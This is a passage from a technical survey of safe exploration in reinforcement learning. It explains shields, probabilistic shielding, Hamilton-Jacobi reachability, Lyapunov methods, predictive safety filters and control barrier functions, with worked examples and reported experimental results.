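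If the agent finishes the first stage before starting the second, it may spend a long time certifying states that it has no reason to visit. Wachi and Sui's early-stopping rule, ES², checks for this by planning in an imaginary MDP that makes leaving the certified set look as attractive as possible. In this MDP, every state that could still be safe counts as safe. States outside the certified set earn the upper bound on their reward, and states inside it earn only the lower bound. If the best policy still never leaves the certified set, the agent stops expanding the set.

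Suppose the best certified square earns at least 5 per step and no other square could earn more than 4. The agent then has no reason to settle outside the certified set. Leaving might still help if a shortcut to the best square runs through uncertified squares, and in that case the rule is to keep exploring.

Wachi and Sui prove that SNO-MDP eventually follows a policy close to the best one within the region it can safely learn, and that ES² preserves this guarantee. A variant called P-ES² also uses the probability that each uncertified state is safe. It usually stops sooner, but it doesn't guarantee a near-optimal reward. Neither rule affects safety.

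On a 40 × 30 grid of Martian terrain with a randomly generated reward, SNO-MDP earned 49% of what an agent with full knowledge would have earned. With ES² it earned 78%, and with P-ES² 81%. SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 59%, and SafeMDP, which doesn't pursue reward, earned 34%. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action. The gain from early stopping is large because the totals include the reward that the agent misses while exploring.

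### Uncertain moves and unknown objects

GoOSE and SNO-MDP still assume that every action has a known, fixed result, but a real rover can skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to random transitions, although the robot must know the probability of each outcome. It requires a return with probability 1, as long as the safety certificates are correct, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel had allowed for unknown probabilities and accepted some chance of never returning.

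Suppose a robot is on a ledge next to its home square. When it tries to go home, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise slides into a ditch. The ditch meets the safety threshold, so sliding into it does no harm in itself. Whether the ledge is returnable depends on whether the robot can get out of the ditch.

The algorithm works this out in repeated passes. In the first pass, it looks for states from which some action has a positive chance of bringing the robot closer to home and no chance of taking it outside the certified states. The ledge qualifies. If the ditch has no exit, the algorithm removes it. In the second pass, the robot may use only the remaining states. Trying to go home from the ledge could land it in the ditch, so the algorithm removes the ledge as well. If the ditch has a safe way back up to the ledge, both states stay. The robot might then slide several times, but it can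 always try again and will eventually get home.

Before heading for a new state, the algorithm also checks every place where the robot could end up, and it permits a move only if all of them are safe and returnable. Moldovan and Abbeel's slope example is not a problem here either, because the robot never takes an action with even a 1% chance of an uncertified outcome.

This requirement is impractical in a continuous space. Sets of states are hard to track without a fine grid, and if skids follow a Gaussian distribution, the robot has some chance of ending up almost anywhere. For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement and combine the uncertainty about $g$ with the uncertainty about where the robot will end up. This gives an approximate mean and standard deviation for the safety value after each move. The robot may make the move if the mean is on the safe side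 of the threshold by at least a chosen number of standard deviations. The robot should still be safe at each moment, but it may get stuck and fail to finish its task.

A continuous path also passes through points between the planned states. If two neighbouring states are exactly at the threshold and a distance $d$ apart, the safety value between them could fall below the threshold by as much as $Ld/2$. The researchers therefore raise the threshold by this amount, calculated for the longest step the robot can take. They also let the robot relax the safety test when it runs out of states to explore. It can reduce the number of standard deviations by 1% at a time, down to a minimum, until more states count as safe. This makes it more likely to finish the task but also more likely to violate the constraint.

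Shinde and colleagues apply the continuous version to a robot arm that has to reach across a table of identical-looking bottles, which may differ in weight and friction. A violation occurs if any bottle tips beyond a set angle. The Gaussian process takes as its input the arm's position relative to the bottle, because measurements at fixed positions on the table would become useless as soon as a bottle moved. What the robot learns by pushing a bottle therefore stays valid wherever the bottle ends up, provided the surface is the same everywhere.

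With several bottles, the robot fits a separate Gaussian process to each one and certifies a position only if it is safe with respect to all of them. The researchers assume that the bottles have little effect on one another. Because the bottles can move, the certified safe set can shrink, which never happens in SafeMDP. A safe position can become unsafe when a bottle moves next to it, and that position may have been on the robot's only safe way back.

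## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield lets an ordinary learning algorithm explore and blocks only the actions that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The method comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to show that a system obeys its specification.

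### From a written rule to a list of safe actions

The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", so $\mathbf{G}(\text{red light} \to \text{stop})$ means that a car must stop whenever the light is red. A safety threshold can only mark certain states as unsafe, but a temporal rule can also forbid certain sequences, such as a valve closing less than three seconds after it opens. The method needs rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps. "The robot must eventually reach its charger" doesn't qualify, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still get there.

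The computation then goes as follows:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine that remembers just enough of the past to detect a violation.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, which lists what could happen next after each action. It tracks only the features that matter for safety. It may include events that never happen in reality, but it mustn't leave out any that can.
3. Combine the two into a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent. The agent picks actions, and the opponent picks any outcome that the abstraction permits. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
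4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. Start with every state that doesn't break the rule. Remove each state in which the opponent has an answer to every action that takes the game out of the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In each state of the winning region, allow exactly those actions that keep the game inside the region whatever the opponent does.

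Step 5 produces the shield. The shield always allows at least one action, because every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the game in that region. It also restricts the agent as little as the abstraction permits, because it blocks an action only if that action could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. As a formula, with one step per second:

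$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100) \\
\land\;& \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \land \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \to \mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \land \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\big) \\
\land\;& \mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \land \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \to \mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \land \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. The agent has to learn this relationship and keep energy use low.

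Suppose the valve is closed, the level is 94 litres and the agent wants to open the valve. In the worst case, the level then rises by 2 litres per second, to 96, 98 and then 100. The calculation works backwards from the overflow. It first removes the state in which the level is 98 and the valve must stay open for one more second. It then removes the state in which the level is 96 and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, because the opponent can force the game from there to the 98-litre state. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to the removed 96-litre state, so the shield blocks that action. The state at 94 stays in the winning region because the agent can keep the valve closed.

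The same reasoning gives the other limits, in whole litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the first two, and the last two follow from the same flow rates. These limits apply once the valve has been in its position for three seconds.

| Action | Worst case | Level at which the shield allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | Rises by 6 litres in 3 seconds | 93 or less |
| Close the valve | Falls by 3 litres in 3 seconds | 4 or more |
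| Keep it open for another second | Rises by 2 litres | 97 or less |
| Keep it closed for another second | Falls by 1 litre | 2 or more |

The game has 602 states, and a computer produced the shield in less than a second. Agents with and without the shield both learned the best policy, but the shielded ones learned it considerably faster.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

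With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs therefore still converge, provided that the agent also observes the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open.

A post-posed shield can protect a policy that has already finished training, even if the agent has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, its designers have to decide how to reward an unsafe action that the shield replaced. They can penalize the action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever breaking the rule. Or they can give it the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it isn't penalized for them. Neither choice guarantees that the final policy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

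The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This lets the agent learn about several actions in one step. In a 15 × 9 grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best route was one that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on a simulated car and on the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out but must not surface without a diver on board. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The shielded submarine never broke these rules. The learning algorithm received only the game's screen images as input, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

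### What someone has to supply

A classical shield keeps the agent out of danger using a safety rule and a model of the relevant dynamics, both supplied by a person. The agent's observations don't change either one, so the shield doesn't learn which states are dangerous.

If the tank's inflow could really reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the game counts as won for the agent when the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. The shield then no longer guarantees anything. The shield also doesn't protect against dangers that the rule leaves out. If very hot water could crack the tank, this shield wouldn't prevent it, because the rule mentions only the water level and the valve.

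The model can be quite crude, however. An engineer who knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second could still build a shield that blocks opening the valve above 84 litres. But some facts are necessary. If the inflow could be as low as half a litre per second, the outflow could exceed it, and the tank could run dry from any level even with the valve open. The winning region would then be empty, and no shield would exist.

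Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that this need is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. Their argument agrees with the impossibility results in the first section. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics as a strong assumption, but one that most shielding methods make.

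### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe outcome, even if the chance is one in a million. In a random environment, this may rule out every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore block an action only if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest alternative.

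Jansen and colleagues use *Pac-Man* as one of their test problems. The player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase Pac-Man. The researchers first recorded how the ghosts moved in small mazes, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was, and turned the counts into probabilities. Their safety model leaves out the dots, which affect only the score. For a large maze, this cuts the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$. For each move, a program called a model checker computes the lowest risk of capture that Pac-Man could achieve over the next ten steps.

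Let $v(a)$ be this risk for action $a$, and let $v^*$ be the risk of the safest action in the same state. A δ-shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta\, v(a) \le v^*.$$

A higher $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. At $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it allows everything. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. The shield always leaves at least one action available, but it sets no fixed cap on the risk. If Pac-Man is in a corner where even the safest move has a 40% risk, the same shield allows risks of up to 80%. If some move has no risk at all, a shield with any positive $\delta$ blocks every move that carries risk.

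A shield can instead use an absolute limit on risk, but in some states there may be no action within it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines absolute and relative limits. Its shield allows every action whose risk over a fixed number of steps is below a limit. If there are none, it allows those whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest.

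Both shields judge each decision separately and assume that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Small risks can therefore accumulate, as they did for the rover that crossed a risky slope 500 times.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prevent this with a violation budget that the agent divides among the states it might reach next. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is zero from A and 20% from B. The agent has to set aside $0.1 \times 20\% = 2\%$ for B, which leaves it a budget of $3\%/0.9$, or about 3.3%, if it ends up in A. If the lowest risk from B were 60%, the action would use 6%, which is over budget. The agent could then choose it at most five times in six, and that often only if the alternative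 had no risk.

In the *Pac-Man* experiments, shielded agents were still caught. The table shows the share of 300 training episodes in which Pac-Man collected every dot; the rest ended with his capture.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Without a shield | With a shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
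| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

Even in the smallest maze, the shielded agent lost about 48 games. In the largest it lost every game, though it survived long enough to raise its average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded by three or four ghosts. A longer horizon would take more computation, and errors in the ghost model would build up over the extra steps. In their other test, a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other vehicles. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

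### When the shield is too strict

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that must cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. The designers train it with a risk limit of either 0.01 or 0.001, which determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. If the only route to the goal passes closer than that, the agent can never reach the goal, so it never receives the reward it needs to learn the route.

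Jansen and colleagues suggest weakening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress, and restoring it once progress resumes. Changing $\delta$ needs no new computation because the shield stores the risk of every action in a table. But weakening the shield lets the agent take more risk when the task is hard, and somebody has to decide how much weakening to allow.

Strictness causes a second problem if the shield also has to learn its model from the agent's experience. Brorholt and colleagues study an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It counts the outcomes of each action, computes an interval for each probability, and periodically recomputes the shield. A "robust" shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an "optimistic" shield uses the best. If an action's risk is somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust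 shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

Suppose the action's true risk of an accident is 10%. With a standard 95% interval (from Hoeffding's inequality), the agent needs about 185 tries to show that the risk is below 20%. If the robust shield blocks the action from the start, the agent never gets to try it, so the action stays blocked forever. Now suppose the true risk is 30%. Under the optimistic shield, the agent needs about 185 tries to show that the risk is above the 20% limit, and about 55 of them end in an accident.

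The robust shield isn't entirely safe at first either. Before the agent has any data, every action that could lead to danger looks about equally risky. In a state where all the actions are like this, none meets the limit, so the fallback rule applies and may allow all of them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore measure safety during training in their simulated environments and don't promise that there will be no violations. Their agent also starts out knowing which states are unsafe and which actions could lead to them, so it only has to learn how often those actions do.

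Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid learning under an unreliable shield by collecting the data first. They assume a sample of transitions from a simulator or earlier runs, and use it to compute a set of possible transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. Their shield keeps the chance of breaking the rule within the budget for every possibility in that set. In their experiments, these shields kept the agent safe, whereas a state-of-the-art shield based on single best estimates could fail to. The guarantee covers all of the agent's training but not the collection of the sample, so if the sample came from a real robot, accidents could have happened while it was being collected.

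### Learning the dynamics from scratch

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) presents AMBS, a method that needs only a label for each state the agent visits, showing whether that state breaks the rule. AMBS uses the agent's experience to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, including future violations.

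Before each action, AMBS simulates 512 possible futures in the world model. Each lasts 15 steps, and a second network estimates the danger from there to step 30. If at least 99% of the futures contain no violation, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy, which AMBS also has to learn, takes over (a later section covers such switching).

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this test is reliable if the world model is accurate enough. With their settings, the model's predicted probabilities for the next state may be off by at most 0.003 in total variation, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Even then, their bound gives only about 75% confidence in each risk estimate from 512 futures. They also prove how much data is enough to reach a given accuracy when the probabilities are estimated by counting how often each next state occurs. In a grid world with four possible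 next states, an accuracy of 0.003 at 95% confidence would take more than ten million tries of each action in each state. These are sufficient conditions, so the method may work with a less accurate model or less data, but we can conclude little from the proofs about a neural network that learns from video.

The AMBS experiments used five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The table lists the total violations during training. DreamerV3 is the same learning algorithm without a shield, and the Lagrangian version adds a penalty for violations.

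| Game | Examples of violations | DreamerV3 | Lagrangian version | AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | Being hit, overheating | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | Stepping out of bounds | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | Being hit, running out of oxygen | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

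AMBS had fewer violations than the other two in every game. Compared with plain DreamerV3, it reduced violations by 97% in *Kung-Fu Master* but only 21% in *Enduro*. Rainbow, an older algorithm with no safety mechanism, had 108,000 violations in *Enduro*, fewer than AMBS. With only one run per game, the results don't show how much the totals vary by chance.

The shielded agent still committed many violations. In *Enduro*, it committed about one every 76 steps. In *Seaquest*, it committed 40,147, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' shield had allowed none in the same game. Only the later rule forbids being hit, but the earlier shield also had the oxygen and diver rules worked out before training began.

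Two newer methods replace the world model with a critic, a network that estimates risk directly. *ProSh* (2025) guarantees safety during training to the extent that its critic is accurate, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. The paper leaves the early stages of training, when the critic is still inaccurate, to future work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) start from a shield that looks only one or a few steps ahead and train a critic to predict whether a whole option, a sequence of actions the agent carries out as a unit, will finish safely. On navigation tasks in LogiCity, a simulated city, they report considerably safer training than with the short-sighted shield and equally good performance.

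A critic or world model that starts without data can't predict the first accident. Until the agent breaks the rule, every state in AMBS's training data has a cost of zero, so the network has no examples of a nonzero cost to learn from. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training. They suggest starting with recorded or expert data, but didn't test this.

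## Computing safe sets for continuous systems

Reachability methods compute which states are dangerous from a system's equations of motion, so they don't have to learn from accidents. As with shields, the computation involves solving a game against an imaginary opponent, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so the states can't be checked one by one.

An engineer's model always omits something, such as wind or worn brakes. Control engineers call the combined effect of these omissions a disturbance and assume a bound on it. A set of states is controlled invariant if some control policy can keep the system inside it forever. It is robust if the policy works against every disturbance within the bound. The safe set is the largest robust controlled invariant set in which every state meets the safety threshold. The speeding car from the first section was already outside this set when it could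 no longer stop before the wall.

### The game and its equation

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, compute the safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the control and $e$ the disturbance, and let $\dot{x} = f(x,u,e)$ be the rate at which the state changes. The margin $m(x) = g(x) - h$ is how far the safety value lies above the threshold. The value function is the worst margin that the system will ever have if the controller and the disturbance both play as well as they can:

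$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{e(\cdot)}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; m(x(t)).$$

The safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$, because from each one some policy $\pi$ keeps the system above the threshold forever.

To compute $V$, the method first considers a game that ends at time $T$. The value $V(x,t)$ at time $t$ then satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

$$\min\Big\{ m(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\, \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\, f(x,u,e) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = m(x).$$

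Here $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the set of disturbances that the bound allows at $x$. Each part of the equation has a plain meaning:

- $V(x,T) = m(x)$ because at the end of the game the only margin left to count is the present one.
- $m(x) - V(x,t)$ can't be negative, because the worst margin from now on can't be better than the margin now. It is zero if the present is the worst moment.
- $\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f$ is how fast the value changes as the system moves. The controller picks $u$ to raise it, and the disturbance picks $e$ to lower it. The result is called the Hamiltonian.
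- Adding $\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}$ gives the total change in value over time. This is zero while the worst moment is still ahead, because getting closer to that moment doesn't change how bad it will be.

The outer minimum is zero because in every state the worst moment is either now or later. A computer solves the equation backwards from $T$ on a grid of states and extends $T$ until the values inside the safe set stop changing. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as a later section explains.

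The learner may take any action while $V(x) > 0$. When $V(x)$ reaches zero, the controller replaces the learner's action with the control that attains the maximum in the equation. This is enough to keep the system safe if the disturbance bound is correct, because a continuous path can't leave the safe set without crossing its boundary.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 6 m/s. According to the engineer's model, full braking decelerates it at 2 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, which is 9 metres here. But the engineer isn't sure about the brakes and allows for the deceleration to be up to 0.5 m/s² lower.

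| Possible loss of braking | Worst-case braking | Distance needed at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m/s² | 9 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 12 m |
| 0.1 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² | About 9.5 m |

If the margin is the distance $p$ to the wall, the value function is

$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the worst-case braking. This is the distance from the wall at which the car would come to rest. It satisfies the equation: driving forward lowers $V$ at a rate of $v$, and full braking in the worst case raises it at the same rate, so the total change is zero.

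With a possible loss of 0.5, a car 10 metres from the wall at 6 m/s has a value of −2, so this state is outside the certified safe set. The car therefore practises braking further away and measures how fast it slows down. Suppose these data reduce the possible loss to 0.1. The value at 10 metres is now about +0.5, so the state is certified. The set has grown without a collision and without the car visiting the new states. The car still has good evidence that 9 metres is too close at that speed, because stopping in that distance would require stronger braking than it can rely on.

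All this assumes the brakes work as well near the wall as they did during practice. If the floor there is wet and the car slows by only 1.7 m/s², it needs 10.6 metres to stop. A car that starts braking 9.5 metres from the wall hits it at about 2 m/s.

### Learning the disturbance bound

The disturbance bound has to be tight enough to leave the learner some freedom. If the car's brakes might lose the full 2 m/s², no distance would be enough, and the safe set would contain only states in which the car isn't moving towards the wall. Earlier researchers had started with a cautious bound and tightened it from data, but they had no principled way to handle noise or extrapolate to new states. In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014) used a GP to do both.

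Their method works as follows:

1. The system measures how its state changes and subtracts what the model predicted. The remainder is a noisy reading of the disturbance in that state.
2. A GP fitted to these readings predicts the disturbance in every state, with a standard deviation.
3. The new bound in each state is the predicted disturbance plus or minus two or three standard deviations.
4. The computer solves the equation again with this bound, which gives a new safe set and a new safety controller.

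The bound can vary from state to state. A quadrotor's model of the air forces may be accurate at the height where it usually hovers but inaccurate near the floor, so the safe set grows first where the data are good.

A 95% interval is correct with a probability of 95% in each state separately, but the probability that it is correct in all of them at once may be lower. Akametalu and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha \ge 0$, the states with $V(x) \ge \alpha$ also form a controlled invariant set, and that the interval only has to be correct on the boundary of one such set. For example, suppose the last two metres before the wall are covered in ice that the car's model doesn't include. A car that starts full braking when $V = 3$ stops at least three metres from the wall and never reaches the ice. If it waited until $V = 0$, it would still be braking when it reached the ice.

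### When the bound is wrong

The car in this example cannot determine that it should brake at $V = 3$. It needs to detect quickly that the model is failing, because computing a new safe set can take seconds or minutes.

In the method of Akametalu and colleagues, the controller compares each new reading of the disturbance with the current bound, which is an interval. If the reading is outside the interval or too close to its edge, the controller treats it as a warning and shrinks the permitted region to the states that are at least as safe as the present one. It does this again after each further warning, and the region stays small until the computer has produced a new model. The system remains safe if the bound still holds at the moment of the warning and is correct on the boundary of at least one of the sets still available.

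Fisac and colleagues instead update the GP as new readings come in and compute the probability that the disturbance in the current state is within the old bound. Suppose the car's bound allows for a loss of 0.1, and new readings shift the estimated loss to 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The probability that the true loss is below 0.1 is then 69%. If the designer requires at least 80%, the safety controller takes over. The learner gets control back once the probability is high enough again.

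This check guarantees only that the value is unlikely to fall at that moment. Fisac and colleagues also describe a check with a guarantee for all future time, which computes the probability that the bound is correct along a whole boundary. This second check takes a lot of computation, and the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points at once. They used the first check, which takes less computation, in their experiments.

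### Quadrotor flights

Both groups tested their methods by controlling the height of quadrotors in a room with a motion capture system. In Fisac and colleagues' first test, the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The safety controller, which assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The quadrotor never crashed, though for a while the learner kept letting it fall and the safety controller had to catch it. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to make it climb, and after about a minute it roughly followed its target height.

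The overrides slowed learning, because data collected while the safety controller is in control don't show what the learner's own commands would have done. Akametalu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that rises steeply as the system approaches the edge of the permitted region. In their simulation of a cart swinging up a pole, the learner with this penalty mastered the task faster and needed fewer overrides.

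In Fisac and colleagues' second test, the quadrotor replaced its cautious bound with a GP bound after ten seconds of flight. The new safe set turned out to be too large. The readings soon approached the edge of the interval, and the safety controller repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the ground. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a set between the first two in size, and there were no more overrides from loss of confidence. The first GP bound in Akametalu and colleagues' test was also too optimistic. The check is necessary because a GP fitted to a few seconds of data can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

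Two further tests compared flights with and without the check:

| Problem | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Initial bound a tenth of the earlier one (Akametalu and colleagues) | Two collisions with the ground | No collision; retreated to the states it rated safest until it had a new bound |
| Fan switched on during the flight (Fisac and colleagues) | Hit the ground repeatedly | No collision; avoided the area near the fan |

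These demonstrations show convincingly that the check can help, but they consist of a handful of flights, too few to estimate a failure rate. The models had only two or three state variables. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) points out that the safety controller worked on the real quadrotor even though the analysis treated the vehicle as a point mass.

### Avoiding the full equation

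#### Lyapunov functions

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) call a state safe if the system can recover from it and return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. They use a Lyapunov function $W(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. If every step lowers $W$ throughout the region where $W(x) \le c$, a system that starts in that region never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. The learner therefore only has to check that $W$ falls over the next step, instead of considering the whole future as in the Hamilton-Jacobi method.

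The learner doesn't know exactly where a step will take it, so a GP predicts the next state as $\mu(x,u)$ with uncertainty $\sigma(x,u)$. A state passes the test if $W$ falls even in the worst case:

$$W(\mu(x,u)) + L_W\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < W(x) - L_{\Delta}\,\tau.$$

Here $L_W$ limits how fast $W$ can change, and $\beta$ is the confidence multiplier. The last term covers the states between grid points. In it, $\tau$ is the largest distance to the nearest grid point, and $L_\Delta$ limits how fast the change in $W$ can vary.

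For example, suppose the state $x$ is a single number, with $W(x) = |x|$ and a grid term of 0.06. From $x = 1$, the model predicts a next state of 0.7, give or take 0.2. The worst case is 0.9, which is below $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$, so the state passes. From $x = 2$, the model predicts 1.6, give or take 0.5. The worst case is 2.1, which is above $2 - 0.06 = 1.94$, so the state fails. If measurements in the certified region reduce that uncertainty to 0.3, the worst case becomes 1.9, and the state passes too.

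The algorithm picks the policy that gives the largest certified region and takes measurements where it can learn something without leaving that region. Then it updates the model and the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network this way to balance a simulated pendulum without it ever falling over.

The method avoids solving a differential equation, but it still has to check every grid point in the region. It also needs a suitable $W$ and a starting policy that works near the goal. A poor choice of $W$ can leave out many safe states, because the certified region can only take the shapes that $W$ allows.

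#### Predictive control with a safe ending

A predictive controller can avoid computing the safe set in advance by planning a few seconds ahead and making sure that the plan ends somewhere safe. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller et al., 2018) does this with a GP model of the dynamics. For each step of the plan, it computes a region that contains the true state with high probability. Every region must meet the constraints, and the last must lie inside a terminal set, where a backup policy is known to be safe.

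The system carries out the first step and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the old one and switches to the backup policy when that plan ends. It therefore always has a safe action available, as long as the predicted regions are correct.

The regions have to allow for errors that repeat. Suppose a plan has 30 steps of a tenth of a second, and the brakes slow the car by 0.1 m/s² less than predicted throughout. Each step adds an error of 0.01 m/s, so the car ends up going 0.3 m/s faster than predicted. If the 30 errors were independent, most of them would cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.05 m/s, but Koller's method doesn't assume independence.

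A short plan limits what the system can do. If the terminal set consists of standing still, every plan must end with the car stopped. With worst-case braking of 1.9 m/s², the car needs 3.2 seconds to stop from 6 m/s, so a two-second plan would limit it to 3.8 m/s, even on an empty road.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) turned this idea into a predictive safety filter, which works with any learner. The learner proposes an action, and the filter looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter leaves it unchanged.

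Predicting the regions can be slow. In *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, Cao and Coogan use the theory of mixed monotone systems to efficiently compute a box that contains the possible future states. This is faster, but the box is usually larger than necessary, which limits the planner's options. The box shrinks as the GP's estimate of the disturbance improves.

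#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $B(x)$ is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller requires that

$$\dot{B}(x) \ge -\alpha B(x),$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. $B$ may fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, so the system can't cross the boundary. At each moment, a small optimisation picks the action closest to the learner's choice that meets this condition.

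The value function from the braking example can serve as a barrier function. With a possible loss of 0.5 m/s², $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 6 m/s, the condition requires the following:

| Distance to the wall | $B$ | Least braking the learner must command |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 | None |
| 18 m | 6 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 3 | 1.25 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 | 2 m/s² (full braking) |

The Hamilton-Jacobi rule would not intervene until 12 metres and would then brake fully. The barrier function brakes earlier and more gently, which avoids rapid switching at the boundary, but it makes only the smallest correction that is sufficient under the model. Fisac and colleagues considered a minimal correction of this kind but preferred the strongest safe action because it leaves more room for error if the model is wrong.

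The calculation is fast enough to run many times a second, even in systems with many state variables. Finding $B$ is harder. If a designer picks $B$ without checking that some available action always meets the condition, the car may reach a state where even full braking isn't enough.

### When the constraint is unknown

The methods so far assume that the designer can specify the forbidden states. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses the case where a robot knows its dynamics but not where the obstacles are. SafeMDP solved this problem for a rover on a grid, but a real car moves continuously and needs space to turn round.

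The robot models the constraint function with a GP and starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe. It then repeats these steps:

1. It looks for a path that leaves the known set and returns to it within time $T$, stays where the GP's lower bound meets the threshold, and passes through a point where the confidence interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide.
2. It drives to that point, measures the constraint function and updates the GP.
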